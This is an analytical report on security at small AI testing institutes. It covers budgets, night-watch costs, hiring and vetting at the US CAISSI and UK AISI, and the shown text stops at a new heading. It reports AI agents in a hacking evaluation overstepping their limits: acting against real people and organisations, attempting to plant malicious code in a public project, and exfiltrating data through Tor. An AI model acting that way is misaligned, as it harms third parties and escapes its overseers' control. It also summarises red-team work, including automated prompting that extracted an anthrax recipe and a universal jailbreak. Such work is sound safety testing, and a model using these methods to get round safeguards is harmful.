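# Budget, Staffing and Facility Constraints on Security at Small AI Testing Institutes

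## What AI testing institutes hold and what it takes to protect it

AI testing institutes are public bodies that examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before the models go on sale. The British and American institutes date from late 2023, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar ones. Staff have access to models that the public cannot yet use, and they keep records of how to make those models misbehave. Spies and criminals have reason to want both, and the institutes are small organisations inside much larger government departments.

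### The American and British institutes

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations". In autumn 2026 the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) traces the change in terminology. The institute stayed inside NIST throughout,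 and "CAISSI" can refer to it at any date.

The latest renaming barely changed the centre's mandate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden malicious behaviour.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the minister in charge changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name was meant to fit a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud. UK AISI also studies whether models behave as their makers intend,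 whether they could copy themselves, and how they sway people's opinions.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

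Companies give the institutes access to their models voluntarily. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. No law makes the companies act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes this point about the US institute, and the British institute has no regulatory power either.

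AI companies can withhold their models from testing institutes. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Reports later that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An institute that depends on goodwill has a second reason to guard what it holds, because a leak could lead a company to withhold its next model. In a possible early sign of this, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after AI agents misbehaved during a UK AISI test in July 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Ticong leaves open whether the episode also led to the September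 refusal.

### What a thief would find

What an institute holds depends on how a company gives it access to a model. In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the company's servers. A tester's program logs in with a secret key, sends questions over the internet and receives answers. The institute holds only the key and the answers, and the company can cancel the key immediately. At the other extreme, the company hands over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the company can't revoke that copy. Other material may be stored in a cloud account (rented computers in a commercial data centre) or in a secure room built and accredited for classified work (in the US, a SCIF).

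The institutes publish little about where they keep things, so the locations below mostly follow from how each kind of access works.

| Material | Where it would sit | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on unreleased models | Model on the company's servers, keys at the institute | Use of a model that nobody can buy, until the company closes the account |
| Versions with safeguards removed | Usually the same | Help with weapons or hacking that the public version refuses |
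| Private test questions and transcripts | Institute machines or cloud account; a secure room if classified | A way to train a model to pass the test, and any dangerous answers on file |
| Unpublished weaknesses and attack tools | Institute machines, and messages to the company | A working attack on a widely used product, until the company fixes it |
| Company documents | Institute machines and shared folders | A plan of the company's defences |
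| Secret model weights | Institute machines, cloud account or secure room | The model itself, permanently |

There is public evidence for every row of the table except the last. The most complete evidence comes from two company accounts published in September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both are more than a year old, and access may have changed since.

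Both companies supplied models without their usual protection. Anthropic gave the institutes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it. OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" variants, which have certain guardrails removed, and switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. OpenAI reported that, by the end of the work, an ordinary attacker trying to develop a universal attack would trigger so many warnings that they would probably be banned. Someone using a tester's stolen account might never face such a ban. OpenAI may well monitor these accounts in other ways, and it mentioned custom security work for this project but gave no details.

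The value of an account also depends on the model it gives access to. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the US with access, according to The Star. An account with access to Mythos would have been worth far more to a hacker than one for an ordinary chatbot.

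Knowledge of a weakness loses its value over time, but at very different speeds. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a technique for hijacking the AI, the flaws let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so stolen details of them would have been useful only briefly. Government testers also found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's safeguards, a method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Anthropic restructured its defences instead of patching that one hole, which presumably took longer. The testers had also built software that improves attacks automatically. This software may be the most valuable thing to steal, since it could keep producing new jailbreaks after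 the company had blocked the old ones.

The stock of unpublished findings in the United States has probably grown. The administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the halt as still in place in November. The halt was not total, since the centre's list of output at NIST has later entries, including one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

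UK AISI has been building its own hacking challenges and simulated attacks since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute gives away many of its software tools but keeps much of its research private. The anthrax session shows why the transcripts matter as much as the questions, since a test that elicits a dangerous recipe also leaves a copy of it on disk.

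Company documents are a less dramatic target but may be more useful to a patient attacker. Anthropic gave testers details of its safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, internal reports and lists of specific prohibited requests. It also gave them live scores from its classifiers, which judge whether an exchange is harmful. OpenAI shared internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor its products. Accounts differ on how far the documents go beyond safeguards. According to The Star's article, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but UK AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". If the article is right, a thief would learn how a company defends its model but very little about how to build one.

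Neither company's list includes secret weights. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently provide CAISSI "with models that have reduced or removed safeguards", which could mean either access through a login or a copy of the weights. The institutes can hold the weights of open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISSI evaluated in April 2026, but anyone can download those. Receiving secret weights is best treated as a possibility that an institute might have to prepare for.

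The May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part in evaluations, which increases the number of people with access. NIST did not specify in its announcement whose rooms and machines they use or what security the companies demand in return. The Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements the same month, without explanation. System cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model, add only a little information. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISSI. A credit shows that testers had access to the model and found a vulnerability, but not where the model was running at the time.

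### The parts of a security operation

A security operation is the people, tools and routines that keep intruders out, watch for them, and respond when they get in. The nearest thing to an official guide for AI testers is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CAISSI helped write it. The guide sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It deals with AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) that overstep their instructions, rather than with intruders, but it builds on NIST's general cybersecurity framework, and much of the groundwork is the same.

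Identity and access comes first. It covers deciding who may open what and checking every login. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives each person only the access their current task needs. At a testing institute, this means that a biologist checking one company's model has no key to another's, and that keys stop working on the day their holder leaves. The guide also applies the rule to agents and singles out any channel through which someone or something could copy model weights.

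Patching means installing fixes for known flaws before anyone exploits them. Testing institutes have an unusual reason to patch promptly, because their hacking tests put capable AI agents on their own machines. NIST, NSA and CISA advise evaluators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

An incident at UK AISI shows how monitoring and incident response work in practice. On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff then found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every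 run and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

An hour is a good response time, but detection was weaker, since the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI conceded that general monitoring had caught the traffic after the fact and that it had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time. The agents were detected because their use of Tor was conspicuous. A thief copying files out through an ordinary cloud service might have gone unnoticed for longer. Still, the case shows that UK AISI has a security team, working alarms and the authority to stop its own research, all of which a small public body might lack.

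Staff vetting means background checks before someone starts and repeat checks afterwards. It is the main protection against anyone who already has a valid login. Guarded premises use locks, badges, guards, visitor rules and secure rooms to keep strangers away from screens and machines, because good software does little if a visitor can steal a laptop.

These parts involve different kinds of cost, and for a small organisation the kind matters more than the total. Some costs are fixed, meaning they hardly depend on the organisation's size, and the clearest example is monitoring a network day and night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one person on watch takes 4.2 employees before allowing for holidays, illness and training, and five or six after. That is nearly a fifth of the posts at an institute with 30 staff, but under 2% at one with 300.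 Response plans and drills are also largely fixed costs, as is a secure room, which needs alarms and accreditation whether three people use it or thirty.

Other costs grow with the organisation. The work of patching increases with the number of machines, and even more with their variety. Access control has a fixed cost plus a charge for each user, and takes some extra work for each company that has its own logins and conditions. CAISSI has announced agreements with five companies. The amount of vetting depends more on how many people an institute hires than on how many it employs. An institute of 30 whose staff stay two years must vet 15 people a year, as many as an institute of 60 whose staff stay four years.

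The protection an institute needs depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. SL1 stops an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 stops a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, equivalent to roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. SL4 covers the standard operations of the leading state hacking agencies, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 covers those agencies' top priorities, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. To reach a level, an organisation's whole defence has to hold, including its staff and physical security, so buying the right products is not enough.

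RAND's scale concerns model weights, but its attackers can be loosely matched to the other things an institute holds. A jailbreak that will stop working within days might tempt a lone professional. The access key to an unreleased model that excels at hacking would interest a rich criminal group or a state, and secret weights could justify the most expensive operation on the scale. None of these attackers will make less effort because the institute is small. CAISSI's allocation for all its work is $10 million a year, the same amount RAND allows an SL4 attacker for a single operation. That comparison alone proves little, since an institute can borrow security services and keep the most valuable material elsewhere. Each kind of access needs a separate assessment of whether the institute's money, people and buildings are enough to keep out the attacker who would want it.

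## What the institutes' budgets can buy

CAISI received a basic budget of $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.) UK AISI has roughly eight times as much. CAISI's budget papers have no line for the centre's own security, so the best way to judge whether it can afford a security operation is to price one part of that operation and compare the result with the whole budget.

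### Ten million or fifteen

Some accounts put CAISSI's budget at $15 million because they include a second source of money. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the federal government, awarded the Commerce Department $10 million for the institute. GSA's announcement, *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, called the money an investment. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calls it a loan and spreads it over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which adds $5 million a year to the $10 million from Congress.

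On that schedule, the extra money ran out in September 2026, which fits the $10 million that ABC News reported in November. If CAISSI has to repay the loan from its own budget, it will have less than $10 million to spend. The fund's money was for evaluation tools, model testing, guidance and research. GSA did not mention protecting the institute's own systems.

The $10 million for the centre is a maximum, so NIST could spend less. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "up to" $10 million for the centre, but "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), President Trump signed the law on 23 January, which was nearly four months into the fiscal year.

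### What the 2027 request would pay for

President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISSI's budget to $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides this into an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. NIST doesn't explain why the base is $1 million above the appropriation. Two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), put the total at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*. They seem to have included an inflation adjustment of nearly $1 million that covers all of NIST's AI work.

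The rest of NIST would shrink. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two-thirds of that drop comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had chosen. The AI increase is the only programme increase NIST lists. CAISI would grow while NIST had less money for the services its units share.

The $16 million would pay for 34 new posts. Fourteen are for AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists. The other 20 are for three IT specialists, three computer scientists, three administrators, two senior cyber offence specialists, two data scientists, two physical scientists, two "members of technical staff", two managers or analysts, and a standards architect. None of the job titles refers to the institute's own security.

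Job titles are weak evidence of what staff do. The IT specialists may well spend part of their time patching machines and managing logins, and a cyber offence specialist who tests the hacking skills of AI models could also test the institute's defences. But they would have to fit this around the work NIST wants the new money for, which is $11 million of rapid testing and $5 million of research and published evaluations.

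The breakdown by type of spending has no security line either:

| Type of spending | Increase |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 million |
| Other services from outside government | $2.1 million |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | $1.9 million |
| Equipment | $1.8 million |
| Goods and services from other federal bodies | $0.6 million |
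| Everything else | $1.5 million |

Several of these categories could contain security spending. A contract with a monitoring company would presumably count as a service from outside government, and new firewalls would count as equipment. The only explicit cybersecurity item nearby is an extra $551,000 for services that the Commerce Department runs centrally. NIST's whole laboratory account shares that sum. The account supports about 2,300 full-time staff, so the increase comes to roughly $240 for each of them. (This is only the increase, and the existing payment may be much larger.)

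The new posts would also cost more in their second year. NIST assumed that a quarter of the staff time would go unfilled in 2027 while it recruits, which saves $1.2 million in salaries. Once all 34 people are in place for a full year, CAISI will need that $1.2 million, plus benefits, before it can add anything else.

NIST would judge the increase only by how many evaluation reports CAISSI publishes. It expects eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve with the money and five without it by 2029. A director who moved $1 million from testing to security would probably do worse on this measure, even if the decision was wise. The measure also looks odd now that the administration has stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

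The request is out of date in another way. IFP points out that NIST prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and argues that the sum is too small for the testing such models require. The list of posts also predates models this attractive to thieves.

### Where the money stands in Congress

Congress first passes an authorisation, which sets how much funding a programme may receive, and then an appropriation, which provides the money. Most of the public argument about CAISSI's budget has been about authorisation, which would not by itself give the centre any money.

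In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, $7 million less than the president requested for 2027. Transformer attributes the figure to a House rule that bars new bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISSI. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, but Transformer's sources say the House rule stopped such amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

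A broader proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would authorise $100 million for the centre. Obernolte wrote it with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and the published text is a discussion draft from 2 June. Transformer judged that the draft's provision overriding state AI laws left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

The $100 million is a rough guess. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the need was probably "closer to $100 million a year", but he had conceded at the committee vote that nobody could yet know the exact amount. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more resources. Both men were thinking about the volume of testing and the staff it needs. In FedScoop's and Roll Call's accounts, neither mentions the cost of protecting the centre.

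The 2027 appropriation is still unsettled. The House committee's bill gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, according to Gates and Szakal, which is slightly below the president's request and 14% below the 2026 level. If CAISSI got its full increase from that total, the money would have to come from other laboratories. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no separate figure for CAISSI.

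The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* said negotiations were continuing in mid-November. A stopgap normally keeps agencies at the previous year's rate of spending and prevents them from starting new programmes, so the 34 posts probably have to wait.

These delays are a particular problem for security. An institute can postpone a research project until its money arrives, but a night watch needs the same number of people every week. A manager who doesn't know in November whether the budget is $10 million or $27 million would take a risk by hiring ten permanent staff for the night watch.

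### How much more Britain spends

The Associated Press story on ABC News put CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Transformer wrote that UK AISI has almost six times CAISSI's funding, which it counted as $15 million, implying a British budget of a little under $90 million. Both ratios come from journalists, and the true figure in pounds may differ somewhat, but a range of $80 million to $90 million is close enough for the comparisons here.

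Transformer also reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. It therefore has more money per employee, but less than twice as much, and can spread its fixed costs over many more people.

IFP calculates that CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure is of little use for working out a security budget, though it may be a fair comment on American priorities. The cost of watching a network depends on the network and on who is trying to break into it, not on the size of the country's economy.

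### IFP's estimate of what CAISSI needs

IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP calls this an "equipped" centre. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million, almost exactly the president's request. It could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but it would drop many secondary tasks and have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners.

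For its model, IFP first estimated how many staff each task would take, after speaking to members of leading AI evaluation organisations and comparing its numbers with those of institutes such as UK AISI. It then assumed a salary of $195,200 for each employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplied this by 1.8 to cover benefits, overhead and support, for a total of about $350,000 per post. IFP uses this rate for everyone, but acknowledges that it is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff.

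In the equipped version, four areas of work come to $52 million:

- developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million)
- monitoring the field and running evaluations ($13.7 million)
- sharing findings and working with industry and other countries ($10.2 million)
- bringing AI expertise into government ($3.5 million)

The other $32 million covers leadership, support staff, a 10% buffer on salaries, outside contracts and computing.

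None of this is specifically for security. The only explicit mention of protection against security threats is about AI companies' intellectual property, which a limited CAISI could not help defend. The multiplier of 1.8 may cover some of the centre's own protection. IFP took that number from NIST's laboratory account in fiscal 2025, where internal operating costs, including salaries, were 1.78 times salaries alone. If those costs include network staff and other shared protection, part of the $350,000 pays for them.

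I would not rely on the multiplier to cover much, however.

NIST's laboratories mostly do open measurement science, so the ratio reflects the security of an ordinary research campus. IFP also left contracted services out of the ratio, so if CAISSI bought monitoring from a company or another federal agency, the cost would be added to the $350,000 per post.

IFP wants CAISI to have more money, which is a reason to suspect that its $84 million total is too high. In April 2026 IFP signed a letter in which the advocacy group ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations urged Congress to increase funding for NIST's AI work. However, the total has no line for security, and a centre that had to build its own security operation might need more than $84 million.

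### The price of a round-the-clock watch

The calculation below is illustrative, and neither institute has published a plan like it. Suppose CAISSI hired its own staff to monitor its network around the clock, with two people on duty at a time so that one could investigate an alarm while the other kept watching.

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them after public holidays, leave, sickness and training. Filling one seat around the clock all year therefore takes about 5.2 people, and filling two takes just over 10. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, staffing both seats costs $3.6 million a year.

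That is 36% of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation, 13% of the $27 million request and 4% of IFP's $84 million. At $350,000 a post, $10 million would pay for about 28 people, ten of whom would monitor screens, and leave nothing for other expenses.

The planned new staff could not keep one person watching the network at all times. If the three IT specialists in the 2027 request did nothing else, they would cover 58% of the hours. Adding both cyber offence specialists would bring this to 97%.

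The cost of the watch depends much more on the number of seats than on the hours each person works. It is $3.8 million at 1,600 hours per person and $3.4 million at 1,800 hours. Staffing one seat instead of two would halve the cost to $1.8 million, but that is still 18% of the current appropriation, and the person on duty would have nobody to take over while they dealt with an intruder.

Pay is the weakest assumption. IFP's rate suits an experienced AI researcher, and many network analysts earn less. NIST's request lists most of its IT specialists at $143,913, and benefits add about 37% across the new posts. At those rates, a two-seat watch costs about $2.0 million. That figure excludes overhead, some of which NIST would pay anyway, and any extra pay for nights and weekends. An in-house watch would probably cost between $2.0 million and $3.6 million.

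| Budget | Amount a year | Share if the watch costs $3.6 million | Share if it costs $2.0 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, 2026 appropriation | $10 million | 36% | 20% |
| CAISSI, with the modernisation money | $15 million | 24% | 14% |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 18% | 10% |
| CAISSI, 2027 request | $27 million | 13% | 8% |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | 4% | 2% |
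| UK AISI, estimated from press reports | about $85 million | 4% | 2% |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | 4% | 2% |

The British row uses American labour costs, so the true share may be lower.

An in-house watch would take a fifth of CAISSI's current budget, even at the cheaper rate. With $27 million the centre could afford one, but only by giving up a good deal of testing. IFP budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs. If that percentage also applies to the limited version, computing would get about $1.8 million, which is less than even the cheaper watch would cost. The watch would be an ordinary expense for an institute the size of UK AISI.

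Watching the network is also only one part of a security operation. The $3.6 million doesn't cover monitoring software, specialists to clean up after a break-in, patching, vetting or secure rooms. Staff who watch the network can't help much without the right alarms. A night shift might have caught UK AISI's misbehaving agents sooner in July 2026, but the evaluation had no real-time monitoring for the shift to watch.

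### Cheaper ways to keep watch

Few organisations of CAISSI's size would run a watch like this alone. The simplest saving is to have staff at their desks during office hours and someone on call the rest of the time, with software that alerts them if something looks wrong. Security at night and on weekends then depends on the alarms and on how fast the person on call can act. This may be adequate against a criminal whose activity is easy to detect, but it is weaker against a patient intruder who copies files slowly.

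An institute could also hire a company that watches many clients at once. Prices vary with the number of machines and the amount of data. For example, if ten clients of similar size split the cost of a $3.6 million watch equally, each pays $360,000, before the company's profit. That is under 4% of CAISSI's current budget.

The contractor would still need help from at least one CAISSI employee who knows what is running and can decide what to shut down. In a laboratory where AI agents practise hacking, much of the normal traffic looks like an attack, and an outside analyst may struggle to tell a test from a real intruder. Adding one post at $350,000 brings the total to about $710,000, or 7% of the $10 million. The contractor's staff might also see sensitive records, so the AI companies whose models are under test may want a say in who is chosen.

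Sharing with the rest of NIST could be cheaper still. NIST's 2026 budget supports about 2,550 full-time staff. Split equally among them, a $3.6 million watch would cost about $1,400 a head, or $42,000 a year for a centre of 30 people. A network as large as NIST's would need more than two people on duty, but even a watch five times the size would cost such a centre about $210,000 a year. However, a service designed for the whole agency might not protect CAISI's most sensitive material.

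Some of the money could come from outside CAISI's own budget. IFP suggests the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year for one-time investments and temporary surges. The fund would suit buying new equipment or fitting out a secure room, but it would be a poor way to pay staff to keep watch, because their wages come due every year.

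IFP also proposes a charitable foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. Creating it would require a new law. Donations might help with fellowships or joint projects. Using them for security would be awkward if the donors included the companies whose models CAISSI tests, since the centre would then depend on those companies' money to maintain its defences.

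NIST's laboratory account is a more dependable source. IFP estimates that about 70% of it is flexible, which gives NIST's leaders considerable freedom to move money between programmes. The full $3.6 million would be about 0.4% of the $844 million that the laboratories received in 2026. Congress's limit of "up to" $10 million may restrict what NIST can give CAISI directly, but it might not apply to a watch that NIST ran for all its laboratories.

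## Short-term hires from industry and staff who leave

An institute has to recruit and keep both night-watch staff, whoever pays for them, and researchers, who hold most of the logins a thief would want. UK AISI hires senior specialists on two-year terms, at salaries far below what some of them could earn at a frontier lab. CAISSI plans to offer permanent posts at similar pay, but it has struggled to keep a director.

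### How the institutes hire

British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, explains that the law allows exceptions, for instance to meet an urgent short-term need or bring in specialist skills. UK AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the experts it wanted were used to starting work about a week after they applied, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

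The Commission responded with a "class approval". A department usually needs permission for each exceptional appointment at senior pay. Under a class approval, the Commission permits several such appointments on agreed conditions before the department has chosen the people. UK AISI's conditions include multiple technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission checks that the institute meets them. The Commission has since raised the allowance for UK AISI's parent department and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

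The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom UK AISI appointed this way, all to temporary posts with 24-month approvals. Most are engineers, researchers or research managers, but one is the chief information security officer, who normally runs an organisation's security operation. The list covers only senior pay bands and omits names redacted for confidentiality, so it can't show how much of the whole staff is temporary.

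The department reported the security chief's appointment on 24 October 2025, along with five other UK AISI appointments. If the security chief's term began around then, it ends in autumn 2027. The appointees may have started on different dates, but several of their terms could end within weeks of one another.

UK AISI also takes people on secondment, meaning that another employer lends them temporarily. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, mentions secondments. Secondees are quick to bring in, but they usually return to their original employer.

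*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists three ways CAISI brings people in: ordinary federal hiring, guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits. Guest researchers and partners generally work for someone else, so more people may have access to CAISI's work than are on its payroll. The centre has offices in Washington and in downtown San Francisco, close to the labs that its staff come from and may return to.

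CAISSI was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cyber experts. The cyber experts would assess whether AI models can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Smith's list of wanted skills doesn't include protecting the centre's own network.

NIST says the 34 new posts in the 2027 budget request are all "full-time permanent". If Congress funds them, CAISSI could hire a security specialist without a fixed end date, which would be an advantage over the British arrangement.

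### Pay at the institutes and the labs

UK AISI's advertisement splits pay into an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". The dollar figures below use the exchange rate in The Star's article, about $195,000 for £145,000.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Total in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
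| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | $114,000–$128,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$155,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | $168,000–$182,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $195,000 |

The allowance makes up 39% to 50% of the total. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to each person's pension, which at the top level is about £21,600 rather than the £42,000 it would be on the total.

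Security staff may not qualify for the allowance, because the advertisement justifies it by the post's need for deep expertise in AI, which a good network analyst may not have. Without the allowance, even the top base salary is £74,605, or about $100,000. The security chief's place on the Commission's list shows that the institute can pay a senior security specialist well, but it is less clear what it can offer people working under that chief.

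In its request, NIST budgets $143,913 a year each for most of CAISSI's new technical posts and $169,279 each for ten at a more senior level. The top British figure is about 15% higher than the amount for the senior posts. NIST could pay some people more than it budgeted, perhaps as much as the $195,200 that IFP assumed.

Frontier labs can pay far more than testing institutes can. The Star reported that many of UK AISI's staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million would be about ten times the most the institute pays anyone below its senior leaders. That comparison applies to sought-after AI researchers, and most security engineers at the labs probably earn much less. The American shortage predates the current boom. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) cites Lynne Parker, a technology official in the first Trump administration, who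 lamented that much higher wages were drawing experts to private labs.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. Some recruits described the job to The Star as a government "tour of duty".

That appeal may be weaker for security staff. In its advertisement, UK AISI promises early access to unreleased models, freedom to pursue research ideas and opportunities to publish. These are good reasons for a researcher to accept a pay cut. Someone hired to close old accounts and check alarms at night gets much less from them, and could do the same work elsewhere for more money.

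### Vetting and the two-year term

Before they can start, UK AISI's recruits need a criminal record check and clearance to the "baseline" standard, which confirms their identity, right to work and employment history. The cyber post in the August advertisement also requires SC (Security Check) clearance, the usual level for regular access to secret material, which adds checks on finances and security service records.

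Applicants for SC clearance should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. The rule is probably flexible, since the institute doesn't require British nationality and the leader of its red team is a 25-year-old American who attended Harvard. But it is still an obstacle for an engineer who has spent a career in California, where several of the leading labs are. The advertisement also lists an existing clearance as an advantage, which helps people from the intelligence agencies.

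Federal employees in the United States undergo a background investigation whose depth depends on the post, and those who handle classified material also need a security clearance. CAISI staff who work only on unclassified tests may never need a clearance, but testers without one can't join the classified testing that the May 2026 agreements allow. A top secret clearance involves a closer look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and personal history, and people who have lived or worked abroad often wait longer to get one.

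UK AISI's advertisement gives no waiting time, and delays vary from person to person. A three-month wait would take up an eighth of a 24-month term, a six-month wait a quarter, and a nine-month wait three-eighths. A new security chief who worked for three months without full access and spent the last two months handing over to a successor would have 19 months, or 79% of the term, to do the whole job.

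Appointment to the British cyber post is conditional on SC clearance, so the wait might come before the term starts and take nothing from the 24 months. The institute would then have an empty post while it waits, and the candidate would have time to accept another offer. Three months is 13 times as long as the week that the Commission describes as normal for these experts. An empty research post might delay a project, but while a security post is empty, either nobody does the work or a colleague fits it in.

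Letting people start early with restricted access would reduce the delay. A new tester could work on open models, and a new security engineer could learn the institute's tools on a test network. This works less well for a security chief, who needs to see the most sensitive systems to protect them.

### Departures from the American centre

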